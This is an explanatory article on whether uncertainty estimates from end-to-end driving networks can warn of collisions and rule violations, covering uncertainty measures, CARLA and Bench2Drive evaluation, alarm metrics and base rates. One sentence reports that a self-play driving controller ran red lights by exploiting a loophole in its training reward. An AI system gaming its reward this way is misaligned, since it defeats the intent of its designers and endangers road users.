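# Predicting Infractions from Model Uncertainty in End-to-End Autonomous Driving

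## End-to-end controllers, infractions and model uncertainty

An end-to-end driving controller is a neural network that turns sensor input, usually camera images and sometimes lidar (laser range measurements), directly into driving commands or a planned path. Such controllers drive well much of the time, but they still hit things, run red lights and leave their lanes. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict these failures a few seconds ahead. One candidate is the controller's own uncertainty, a number computed from the network that should rise when its output is less trustworthy. Whether this number gives usable warning has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on the controller and the type of failure.

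The older alternative is a modular system, in which separate programs detect objects, predict their movement, plan a route and operate the controls. Stanley, the car that won a 2005 desert race for driverless vehicles, ran about thirty such modules. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) compares the two designs. Modules pass on only the information that engineers chose in advance, typically boxes drawn around objects. A single network can use anything in the image, such as headlights reflecting off other surfaces when the oncoming car is hidden. The drawback of a single network is that engineers have few intermediate results to inspect when the car does something wrong, which is one reason to want a warning signal.

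### From steering angles to planned paths

Most end-to-end controllers learn by imitation. Engineers record an expert driving, pair the sensor data at each moment with the expert's action, and adjust the network's weights until its outputs are close to those actions.

The best-known early example is DAVE-2, later renamed PilotNet, from the chip maker NVIDIA. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, drew their training images from about 72 hours of human driving. The network had nine layers and about 250,000 parameters. It took one image from a front camera and produced one number, the inverse of the turning radius, and training minimised the average squared difference between that number and the human's steering:

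$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $f(x_i)$ the network's steering and $y_i$ the human's. That steering was the only training signal: nobody separately taught DAVE-2 to find the outline of the road. Good human driving contains few examples of recovering from a bad position. The team therefore added images shifted and rotated as if the car had strayed, each paired with steering that would bring it back within two seconds.

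The early version of PilotNet output a steering angle. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, point out that the same angle produces different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the slope. It also does not show where the car is heading next. Later versions therefore output a desired trajectory, which a separate controller follows. The early version also had no route planning, so a human had to take over at intersections.

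Current controllers routinely plan a path, but they do so in different ways. Some score candidate paths. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) takes images from six cameras, combines 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles, and follows the highest-scoring combination. Others use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible path. *DriveSafer* (2026) builds on DiffusionDrive, which starts from noise around a few typical trajectories and needs only two refining steps. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) builds on a model trained on both images and text, and uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, to turn noise into a path of 20 points.

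In CARLA, an open driving simulator used in much of this research, the expert demonstrations now mostly come from another program. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) names two popular ones, the rule-based PDM-lite and Think2Drive, which learned by trial and error. Both are "privileged", meaning they can read facts directly from the simulator, such as where the other cars are, that the controller has to work out from its sensors.

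### What counts as an infraction

An infraction is a collision or traffic-rule violation that a simulator or study records. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports CARLA results for collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects, red-light and stop-sign violations, driving off the road and deviating from the route. It also lists timeouts and blocked vehicles, which are failures to finish rather than dangerous acts. Studies of simple steering networks record far fewer types of infraction, mostly leaving the lane or the road, because a network that controls only the steering cannot meaningfully run a red light.

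There is little reason to expect infractions that look alike in a table of results to share a cause. For lane departures, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) distinguishes failures caused by unfamiliar conditions, such as snow or night for a network trained in sunshine, from failures caused by defects in the network, such as inadequate training data. In diffusion-based controllers, a departure can also come from the geometry of the planned path. *FeaXDrive* (2026) reproduced two of these controllers and found that leaving the drivable area was a major source of their worst-scoring plans. It argues that existing methods neglect whether a generated path is physically feasible.

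Collisions with other traffic often depend on what other road users do. In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) built a CARLA controller whose two most common infractions were moving into an occupied lane and failing to yield at an intersection.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* inspected 110 traffic-light violations by a controller that had learned by driving among copies of itself. It estimates that about 84% happened when the light changed after the car had already crossed the stop line. In the other 16%, the controller was exploiting a loophole in its training reward. Neither cause looks much like ignorance, and the network's outputs may well have been steady throughout. This was one controller, trained by reward rather than imitation, so the percentages will not carry over to others.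 Still, a warning signal that works for cars sliding off snowy roads could easily be useless for red-light violations.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied the older statistical distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to deep learning for images. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited training and could be reduced with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or real ambiguity in the situation and would remain even with more data of the same kind. For example, a network trained only on motorways should have high epistemic uncertainty when shown a dirt track. A pedestrian hesitating at the kerb creates aleatoric uncertainty, however many pedestrians the training data contain.

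The difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters for warnings because, as Kendall and Gal stress, aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data (*out-of-distribution* inputs). But Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either kind depending on the type of model and its inputs. For example, a car hidden behind a lorry creates irreducible ambiguity for a single front camera, but adding a sensor with a better view removes much of it.

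### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

An ordinary network produces one output per image, with no estimate of how reliable it is. The two standard methods for estimating uncertainty both produce several outputs per image and measure how much they differ.

Monte Carlo dropout reuses a trick from training. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which stops the network from leaning too heavily on any few of them. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, and the procedure for each camera image is then:

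1. Copy the image $T$ times.
2. Run each copy through the network with a different random set of units switched off.
3. Collect the $T$ outputs.
4. Use their average (or the most frequent answer) as the driving command, and their spread as the uncertainty.

In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018) did this for PilotNet-style networks with $T = 128$. They ran all 128 copies as a single batch, so a desktop computer could keep up with the simulator's six frames per second.

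A deep ensemble gets its spread of predictions from several networks that share an architecture and training data but start from different random weights. All of them run on each image. The networks should agree where the training data determine the right answer and differ where the data do not. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, five networks is a common choice, with diminishing returns beyond that.

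Ensembles generally give better uncertainty estimates than Monte Carlo dropout. The thinned-out networks in Monte Carlo dropout share one set of weights, so their errors are highly correlated. Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. This is a problem for a safety signal, which needs to work in unfamiliar situations. However, an ensemble of five networks needs five times as much storage and compute for training and driving as a single network. *Mimir* (2025), which describes a diffusion-based driving system, gives these demands as an objection to using ensembles for driving plans.

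### Four ways to measure the spread

For a network that outputs a steering angle, the natural measure is the *variance* of the sampled angles $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_T$ around their mean $\bar{y}$:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat{y}_t-\bar{y})^2$$

Suppose five passes give 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 degrees. The mean is 2.0, the squared deviations are 1, 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 1, and the variance is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5 square degrees. Now suppose another image gives −6, −5, 2, 7 and 12 degrees. The mean is again 2.0, so the car would steer exactly as before, but the variance is 238 / 5 = 47.6. Only the spread separates the two cases. (The version in Michelmore and colleagues adds a constant for observation noise. It is the same for every image and does not change which images rank as more uncertain.)

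Variance across passes has a blind spot, which follows from how these networks train. If half the drivers in the data swerve 20 degrees left around an obstacle and half swerve 20 degrees right, the output that minimises squared error is zero: straight ahead. Every pass may agree on zero, and the variance will then be close to nothing. Kendall and Gal deal with part of this by giving the network an additional output, its own estimate of the noise. Writing $s$ for the logarithm of the estimated noise variance, each example contributes

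$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-s}(y-\hat{y})^2+\tfrac{1}{2}s$$

to the training error. A large $s$ shrinks the first term, which helps when the steering is hard to predict, but the second term charges for it everywhere. The network therefore learns to raise $s$ only where its errors really are large. Total variance is then the average of the estimated noise variances (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of the predicted angles (the epistemic part).

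The other three measures need a network that outputs probabilities over a set of classes. Michelmore and colleagues obtained one by dividing the simulator's steering range, from −25 to +25 degrees, into 200 classes, each a quarter of a degree wide. Let $p_t(c)$ be the probability that pass $t$ gives to class $c$, and $\bar{p}(c)$ its average over all passes.

The *variation ratio* looks only at each pass's top choice. If the most popular class comes top in $f$ of the $T$ passes,

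$$\text{variation ratio} = 1-\frac{f}{T}$$

*Predictive entropy* measures how evenly the averaged probabilities are spread:

$$H(\bar{p}) = -\sum_{c}\bar{p}(c)\log\bar{p}(c)$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

*Mutual information* subtracts the entropy that the individual passes have on average:

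$$I = H(\bar{p})-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)$$

The remainder comes from disagreement between passes. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much less uncertain the answer would be if one knew the right model parameters. Researchers therefore use it to measure epistemic uncertainty, and use the average entropy of the passes to measure aleatoric uncertainty.

The table below shows the effect of the subtraction for a choice between left and right. The averaged probabilities are 50/50 in the first two rows, so predictive entropy is 0.69 nats (ln 2) in both.

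| Output of the passes | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of a pass | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass gives 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half give left with certainty, half give right with certainty | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Half give 60/40 for left, half give 60/40 for right | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

The top row shows the desired result at an ordinary fork where drivers in the training data went both ways. The network has learned the ambiguity, and all its versions give similar predictions. In the second row, each version gives a confident prediction but the predictions conflict, which suggests a situation that the training data never settled. Predictive entropy cannot distinguish these two cases, so a warning system based on it would raise an alarm at every fork. The variation ratio can miss ambiguity altogether. If every pass gives left 51% and right 49%, the ratio is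 zero because left always ranks first, even though the two probabilities are nearly equal.

The bottom row shows a weakness of mutual information. Half the passes favour left and half favour right, yet mutual information stays low because each pass is so unsure that the disagreement adds little to the total uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg list this among the known criticisms. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a harsher one, that existing ways of estimating mutual information do little better than chance when the data contain appreciable aleatoric uncertainty, as data from busy traffic surely do. Mutual information is probably still the best motivated of the four measures for spotting unfamiliar situations, but a low value is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

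### Controllers that sample whole trajectories

These formulas are easy to apply to a controller that scores a set of candidate paths, provided the scores are probabilities, because the entropy over the paths is then simple to calculate. However, a single pass through a network can produce confident probabilities for inputs far from anything in the training data, a problem that Michelmore and colleagues describe for classifiers in general.

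Measuring uncertainty takes more work with diffusion controllers. Each run starts from fresh random noise and ends in a slightly or wholly different path, so many runs are needed to see how much the plans vary. Wintel and colleagues draw 128 trajectories per frame from their controller, EnDfuser. Each trajectory has eight points a quarter of a second apart, or sixteen coordinates, whose combined spread is hard to interpret. They therefore convert every trajectory into the speed and heading it implies. Speed is the distance between two points half a second apart, doubled to give metres per second. The variance of the 128 speeds is their main uncertainty signal. They set heading aside partly because CARLA's route markers already fix where the car should go, leaving speed as the main unknown. Sampling in parallel slows the controller only slightly, to about 29 frames per second, compared with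 33 for the system it extends.

All 128 trajectories in a frame come from one trained network, not a deep ensemble, despite the phrase "ensemble diffusion" in the paper's title. Their spread therefore mostly reflects variety that the network learned from its data, which is closer to aleatoric than epistemic uncertainty. Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that variance alone cannot separate the two. One could estimate epistemic uncertainty by comparing trajectories from several separately trained networks, but this would take several times the compute.

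Variance also doesn't show whether the trajectories form one cluster or several. If half the trajectories stop and half continue at 8 metres per second, the mean speed is 4 metres per second and the variance is 16. A single broad cluster around 4 metres per second can have the same variance, but it describes a different situation. In *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026) present a model that gives a probability to each distinct future and a separate spread around each one. They test it on pedestrian forecasting and robot control. The model estimates the spread without repeated sampling, which they consider too slow for real-time control when each sample needs a full denoising run.

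Comparing networks by their means also discards the shape of their distributions. If one network's trajectories cluster around 4 metres per second and another's split evenly between stopping and 8, their means are equal and the variance between means is zero. Mutual information computed over the full distributions would still reflect the difference, as *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) explains for continuous outputs generally.

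### Uncertainty signals and trained failure predictors

Each measure so far is an *uncertainty signal*, a number computed from the controller without training on failures. Turning one into an alarm requires a threshold. Grewal and colleagues set theirs from uncertainty scores recorded while the car drives normally, so their method needs no examples of crashes.

A *trained failure predictor* is a separate model that learns from recorded failures. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) train one in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They run an already trained controller on CARLA routes and log its infractions (collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and route deviations). They label each moment "positive" if an infraction follows within two seconds. Then, without changing the controller, they train a small model to predict that label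 from the controller's internal representations of other road users, the car's own motion and the map. The small model is little more than a weighted sum for each represented element, pooled so that one high-risk element can outweigh many harmless ones.

Both methods produce a score that is meant to rise before a failure, and papers often plot the two side by side, but they rest on different evidence. The uncertainty signal relies on the hypothesis that a network's outputs waver before it fails. If a controller runs stop signs while its outputs stay steady, the signal gives no warning. The failure predictor doesn't need this hypothesis. It could learn that a certain kind of steady plan ends badly, provided the recordings contain enough examples. However, it needs recorded infractions, which are easy to collect in a simulator and very hard to collect on a road. Liang and colleagues collected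 them separately for each of the three controllers they studied. The predictor may also miss kinds of failure that are absent from the recordings, since these may not resemble the recorded ones.

Some methods are hard to classify as either uncertainty signals or predictors that use knowledge of failures. Kendall and Gal's noise output is learned from ordinary training examples, so it is still an uncertainty signal. Knowledge of failures more often enters through the choice of threshold. Michelmore and colleagues compared candidate thresholds against 200 images that they had labelled by hand as safe or unsafe. The signal doesn't depend on those labels, but a threshold chosen using them does, and its success rate on the same images will look better than it should.

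## How warnings are scored in simulation

To score a warning signal, researchers need a record of when the controller failed. Recorded driving can't provide these failures because the controller's outputs don't move the recorded car, and crashing real cars is expensive. Most studies therefore let the controller drive in a simulator until something goes wrong, then check whether the signal rose beforehand. The simulator determines which infractions can occur.

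### The Udacity track simulator

The online school Udacity published a simple simulator, built on the Unity game engine, in which a car drives round a circuit. It suits PilotNet-style steering networks. The simulator labels every frame as on or off the track, so nobody has to judge by eye when a failure began. Grewal and colleagues try to predict 265 failures, some caused by bad weather or darkness and others by defective networks.

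In all 265 cases the car leaves the track, and none of the tests involve traffic lights, right of way or pedestrians. Timing is also imprecise. Michelmore and colleagues could set the throttle but not the speed, so "three seconds before the crash" covers different lengths of road in different runs. The recordings that Grewal and colleagues used came from several machines with different frame rates, so they define their windows in seconds rather than frames.

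### CARLA and its driving score

CARLA can simulate most of the conditions that the Udacity simulator cannot. Research teams submit controllers to its public leaderboard, which tests them on set routes that include motorways, city streets and rural roads, by day and night, in rain and fog. The car has to merge, change lanes, obey signals and give way to emergency vehicles and pedestrians. The other road users are still programs and the images are still computer graphics, so erratic human drivers and dirty lenses are mostly missing.

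CARLA's version numbers don't follow release order. Version 0.10.0 came out in December 2024 and moved CARLA to a newer graphics engine. Version 0.9.16 followed in September 2025 on the old engine, and in April 2026 it was still the newest entry on CARLA's release list. Researchers still use the 0.9 versions, and *MOVER* (2026), a November paper on driving planners, ran on 0.9.15. The engine matters for uncertainty because it determines what the camera images look like, so images from one engine may well be unfamiliar to a network trained on images from the other.

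The leaderboard's main result is the *driving score*. The current definition, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, is

$$\text{driving score}=R\times P,\qquad P=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $R$ is the percentage of the route completed, $n_j$ the number of infractions of type $j$, and $c_j$ a coefficient for severity. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle, 0.6 for a fixed object, 0.4 for a red light and 0.25 for a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 / 2.1, or about 48.

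Before March 2025, under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A car could therefore score higher by stopping early, as Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*. For example, a car that hit one vehicle in every tenth of its route would get 20 × 0.6² = 7.2 points if it stopped after two tenths, but only 100 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6 if it finished. Under the new rule, the same car gets 8.3 points for stopping and 12.5 for finishing. CARLA advises against comparing scores across the two versions.

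The driving score measures the controller's performance. The infraction log is more useful for scoring warnings because it gives the type and place of each event. CARLA's sample log gives coordinates for a red-light violation but no time, so researchers have to match events to frames themselves. Events can also be logged late. CARLA records a route deviation only when the car is more than 30 metres from its route, which takes nearly four seconds at 8 metres per second even if the car drives directly away. An alarm at the moment of the wrong turn would then fall outside a two-second window before the logged deviation and count as false.

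### Bench2Drive's 220 routes

Bench2Drive, a set of CARLA routes, has become the usual test for recent end-to-end controllers. Its 220 routes cover 44 scenario types, 23 weather conditions and 12 towns, according to *BLUE* (2026). Each route is about 150 metres long and contains one dangerous situation. A controller passes a route if it finishes without any infraction that lowers its driving score.

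Short routes make it easy to see which situation caused a failure, but they reveal little about sustained driving, and the controllers have already seen the towns in training. Zimmerlin and colleagues' controller scored 84 on Bench2Drive but only 5.6 on the secret routes of Leaderboard 2.0. Those routes are much harder, and the old multiplicative penalty sharply lowered scores on long routes. The leaderboard's public validation routes average 12 kilometres, with around 100 scenarios each.

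Bench2Drive results can also come from different versions of the route set. Release 0.0.4 introduced a new set of 220 routes, which Liang and colleagues use as an additional test, but *MOVER* still reports results on the original 220. A separate CARLA benchmark, Fail2Drive, covers rarer situations, and *BLUE* describes it as 100 standard routes and 100 unusual ones.

Bench2Drive's own software, which converts a controller's planned path into steering, has a more serious problem. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that it often steers towards the next navigation point on the route instead of following the path. In some scenarios it did so in more than half of all frames. When they disabled this behaviour on a ten-route subset, the driving score of UniAD, a widely cited controller, fell from 53 to 20, while VAD, another common baseline, stayed at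 52. A dummy program that used no sensor data and drove towards the navigation points at 5 metres per second scored 49.

When the software steers instead of following the network's plan, a wild plan may do no harm, and an alarm that was right about the plan then counts as false. The software also places the navigation points roughly ten times further ahead than in the training data. That mismatch, rather than anything on the road, could raise an uncertainty signal. UniAD and VAD are among the controllers that Liang and colleagues monitored, but nobody has measured how much these flaws affect warning results.

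### Turning a score into an alarm

A monitor produces a number for every frame. To count hits and misses, researchers need a *threshold*, above which the number triggers an alarm, and a *warning window*, the period before an infraction in which an alarm counts as correct. They also have to decide what counts as one case.

| Study | One case | Cases that should trigger an alarm | Cases that should not |
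|---|---|---|---|
| Michelmore and colleagues | A moment | A set number of seconds before a crash, give or take 0.25 | The same time before a moment of normal driving |
| Grewal and colleagues | The highest score in a short window | Windows up to three seconds before the car leaves the track | Windows of normal driving |
| Liang and colleagues | A frame | Every frame in the two seconds up to an infraction | All other frames |

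Liang and colleagues count by event as well as by frame, and the results can differ widely. CARLA runs at 20 frames per second in their tests, so a two-second window contains 40 frames. A monitor that flags four of them scores 10% by frame but 100% by event. The event score matters more to a driver, since one timely alarm is enough. But it ignores how often the monitor sounds on safe road, so false alarms need to be measured as well.

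The length of the window also affects the results, because a longer window counts earlier alarms as correct and turns more frames into positives. When Liang and colleagues lengthened the scoring window for the same trained monitor from one second to three, its PR-AUC (defined below) rose from 0.18 to 0.32.

### The measures

Every case ends up as a true positive (TP, a correct alarm), a false positive (FP, a false alarm), a false negative (FN, a missed failure) or a true negative (TN, correct silence). Three ratios follow:

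$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Recall is the share of failures the monitor detected. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that set off an alarm.

The *F3 score* combines precision and recall in one number, with a strong preference for recall:

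$$F_3=\frac{10\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{9\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Grewal and colleagues chose F3 because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. F3 is 0.91 when recall is 100% and precision is 50%, but 0.53 when the two values are swapped. Favoring recall makes sense for safety, but it can also give a high score to an alarm that never switches off. Such an alarm has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of cases that precede a failure. Its F3 is 0.91 if that share is half, but only 0.09 if the share is 1%. An F3 score is therefore hard to judge without knowing the share.

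Two measures don't require choosing a threshold. *ROC-AUC* is the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, however common failures are. *PR-AUC* is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Its chance level is roughly the share of positive cases, so a PR-AUC of 0.26 is poor if a quarter of the frames precede an infraction but respectable if only one in fifty does.

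*Event recall* is the share of infractions with at least one alarm inside the warning window. Liang and colleagues count only the first infraction on each route and require the alarm to come strictly before it. *Lead time* is the time from the earliest alarm in the window to the infraction. They use a penalised lead time, which counts each missed infraction as zero. If a monitor warns of three infractions 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds ahead and misses a fourth, its penalised lead time is 3.5 / 4, or about 0.9 seconds, while the average over the three it caught is about 1.2 seconds. Without the penalty, a monitor could get a high average by catching only the easy cases. The window caps lead time at two seconds, even if an alarm sounds ten seconds before the infraction.

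### Rare failures and false alarms

Precision depends heavily on how often failures happen. Writing $\pi$ for the share of cases that precede a failure, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Michelmore and colleagues report a 73% hit rate and a 28% false alarm rate for crashes three seconds ahead. If half the cases precede a crash, an alarm with these rates has a precision of 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.28), or 72%. If only one case in a hundred precedes a crash, then 100 out of 10,000 cases do, and the alarm sounds for 73 of them. It also sounds for 28% of the 9,900 safe cases, which is 2,772. Only 73 of 2,845 alarms are then right, a precision of about 2.6%. The monitor distinguishes crash cases from safe ones equally well in both examples, so its ROC-AUC would be the same.

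Assuming that one frame in a hundred is positive is still generous. A car that commits one infraction per hour, with a two-second window, has 40 positive frames out of 72,000. At the same recall and false-positive rate, about one flagged frame in 700 would be correct. Even with one positive frame in a hundred, reaching 50% precision at the same recall would require lowering the false-positive rate from 28% to 0.7%.

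Failures are common in simulation tests, which makes a warning look more precise than it would be on a car that rarely fails. Bench2Drive puts a dangerous situation on every 150-metre route, and monitoring studies often use weak controllers. Zimmerlin and colleagues list pass rates of 16% for UniAD and 15% for VAD on the original benchmark. Precision measured in such tests can't carry over to a car that rarely fails, but ROC-AUC can in principle, if the failures are of the same type. Low precision is much more tolerable when the alarm only eases off the accelerator than when it triggers an emergency stop.

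A frame-level false-positive rate that seems low can also produce many false warnings. At 20 frames per second, an hour of driving has 72,000 frames. At a rate of 5%, the level at which Liang and colleagues compare monitors, a monitor flags 3,600 frames per hour of safe driving, which add up to three minutes.

A driver would hear far fewer than 3,600 separate alarms, because frames a twentieth of a second apart look almost the same, and a monitor that flags one will usually flag the next few too. If each burst of flagged frames lasts one second, there are 180 alarms an hour. If each lasts five seconds, there are 36, which is still one every 100 seconds. Two monitors with the same 5% rate can therefore differ greatly in how annoying they are. False alarms per hour would be a more useful figure for car designers, provided the study also states how long a gap has to be before a new burst counts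 as a new alarm.

### What a random alarm would score

Event recall has a chance level that is easy to overlook. Suppose a monitor knows nothing and flags 5% of frames, each independently at random. The probability that it flags none of the 40 frames in a two-second window is 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%. The chance level of event recall is therefore

$$1-0.95^{40}\approx 0.87$$

A coin-flipping monitor would "predict" 87% of infractions at a false-positive rate that looks strict. Its penalised lead time would be about 1.2 seconds.

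Real alarms come in bursts, which lowers the chance level for event recall because the same 5% of frames touches fewer windows when packed into fewer, longer bursts. If the bursts fall at random and last a quarter of a second, a little over a third of the windows contain a flagged frame. With one-second bursts, about 14% do. The chance level at 5% therefore depends on how jumpy the signal is, and a jumpier signal gets a higher event recall by chance alone.

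One monitor that Liang and colleagues tested on Bench2Drive shows this effect. It ranked frames no better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.496, but still had an event recall of 32%. An event recall of 50% from another monitor should be compared with roughly that figure, not with zero. A better baseline would shift each monitor's own bursts of warnings in time, or swap them between routes, and then recompute event recall. This preserves the clustering but removes any real connection with the infractions.

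### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Choosing a threshold on the test data makes a monitor look better than it is, because the choice fits chance patterns in that sample. A signal that is pure noise has a true gap of zero between its hit rate and its false-positive rate. But if it is tested on ten moments before crashes and ten safe ones, the largest gap at any threshold will average 23 percentage points. With 100 of each, the average is still about 8 points.

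Studies differ in how far they avoid using the evaluation results to choose the threshold. Michelmore and colleagues choose theirs from the same curve that gives the 73% and 28% figures. Grewal and colleagues take more care, fitting a statistical distribution to their scores from normal driving and setting the threshold where false alarms should be rare. But they try five levels of strictness and report each method at the level that worked best on the evaluation data, which brings back some of the bias. From dozens of configurations, they also report only the best three for each uncertainty method.

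In their main comparison, Liang and colleagues set each monitor's threshold on the test routes themselves, choosing the value that gives the highest frame recall while flagging no more than 5% of safe frames. This is a reasonable way to compare monitors because the same false-positive limit applies to all of them. An engineer, however, would have to set the threshold before the car drives on new roads. Liang and colleagues test this separately by setting thresholds on validation routes. The false-positive rate on the new Bench2Drive routes then ranges from 2.7% to 6.4%, depending on the controller. A rate of 6.4% means almost 1,000 more flagged frames per hour than the nominal 5%.

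### Routes as the independent units

Grewal and colleagues evaluated more than 380,000 images in simulation, but these contain 265 failures. Forty consecutive frames before one collision show the same cars in nearly the same places, so they amount to one observation of a failure. Treating them as forty separate observations makes error bars far too narrow.

If frames from one drive appear in both training and test data, a trained failure predictor could learn what the road looked like just before a particular crash and then recognise it in neighbouring test frames. Liang and colleagues avoid this by assigning each of the 220 routes to only one group, with 132 for training, 44 for validation and 44 for testing.

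With one infraction per route, 44 test routes supply at most 44 events, which is a small sample. If the true event recall is 50%, a single test of that size will often give anything from 35% to 65%. Better controllers produce even fewer events. *MOVER* reports a planner that passed 198 of the 220 routes, so a test group of 44 would have only four or five failed routes. A monitor for such a controller needs many more test routes, or harder ones, before its event recall can be estimated reliably.

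Even splitting the data by whole routes does not make the training and test sets fully independent. Bench2Drive has about five routes for each scenario type, so a random split leaves most types in both sets. A trained predictor could partly be learning that this controller does badly at construction sites. That is useful, but a test on new scenario types would be needed to show whether the predictor can recognize danger more generally. Uncertainty signals can gain less from the overlap because they are not trained on the failures.

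Retraining the controller changes the results too. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, trained each CARLA controller three times from different random starts and tested each copy three times. One design had an average driving score of 39, with a standard deviation of 9 points between copies. Copies that drive this differently presumably also fail in different places, so a monitor's score on a single copy may partly reflect that copy's particular mistakes.

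## Why uncertainty might track infractions, and what guarantees cover

A test can show that uncertainty rose before the crashes in that test. Expecting the same from other controllers on other roads requires a reason why it should rise. The usual reason is an argument with four premises:

1. Input unlike the training data raises the network's epistemic uncertainty.
2. The same unfamiliar input causes control errors.
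3. The errors compound, because each one moves the car somewhere less familiar.
4. The compounded errors end in an infraction.

If all four premises hold, uncertainty should rise before an infraction, leaving time for a warning. Each premise holds in some cases and fails in others. The argument also covers only infractions that begin with something unfamiliar to the model.

### Unfamiliar input, uncertainty and control errors

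Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both rely on the first premise, and a CARLA experiment gives some support for it. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) followed the 2018 crash experiment with a test in which a car steered by a neural network approached a stationary vehicle in conditions absent from the network's training data. Mutual information spiked as the car got close.

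However, the sampled networks show how much steering predictions differ, not whether the image is familiar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a network trained to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane with complete confidence if the aeroplane has features that separate cats from dogs. They tested 14 image classifiers with standard single-pass confidence measures. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the measures also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

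Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to fix this, but Li and colleagues argue that it fades as training data grow. With enough data, all plausible versions of a network converge on the same predictions, even though new kinds of object still exist. In a small test with three image classes, detection of unfamiliar images got worse as they added training data. If the same happens in driving, controllers trained on more data will give a weaker uncertainty signal. These results all come from classifiers, so they don't show how large the effect would be in driving.

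Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) report the driving case closest to the aeroplane in *PlanT 2.0*. Their CARLA planner, PlanT 2.0, receives a list of nearby objects from the simulator instead of camera images, so they could move a single object and see how the plan changed. When they removed the cones behind a roadworks sign, the planner did not react to the obstacle. It still swerved when they moved the whole site into the opposite lane. The planner had learned to respond to cones in a standard arrangement. Several copies trained on the same recordings would probably learn the same response and agree with each other, though the study did not measure uncertainty.

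The same experiments show how unfamiliar input causes errors. PDM-Lite, the program that supplied the demonstrations, always changes lanes in much the same way. When Gerstenecker and colleagues placed the car unusually close to an obstacle, the planned path changed lanes too gradually and ran into it. Leaving one town out of the training data cut the planner's score on routes in that town from 28.6 to 13.4, although some of the drop may come from less varied data overall.

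But controllers can also handle many conditions that were missing from their training data. Michelmore and colleagues trained their networks only at clear noon, and one of them still drove a roundabout safely in 91% of runs across several kinds of weather. In those runs, a signal that detected every change in the weather would have raised mostly false alarms. Engineers also try to build networks whose outputs stay the same when the lighting changes, and the more they succeed, the less useful those outputs are for detecting the change.

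### Compounding errors

In closed loop, where the controller's outputs move the car, an error changes what the camera sees next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard analysis. Suppose an imitator picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in situations that the expert would encounter. Over $T$ steps one might expect about $\epsilon T$ errors. But the first error can take the car somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case every later action is wrong too. That first error can come at any of $T$ steps and spoil up to $T$ others, so

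$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

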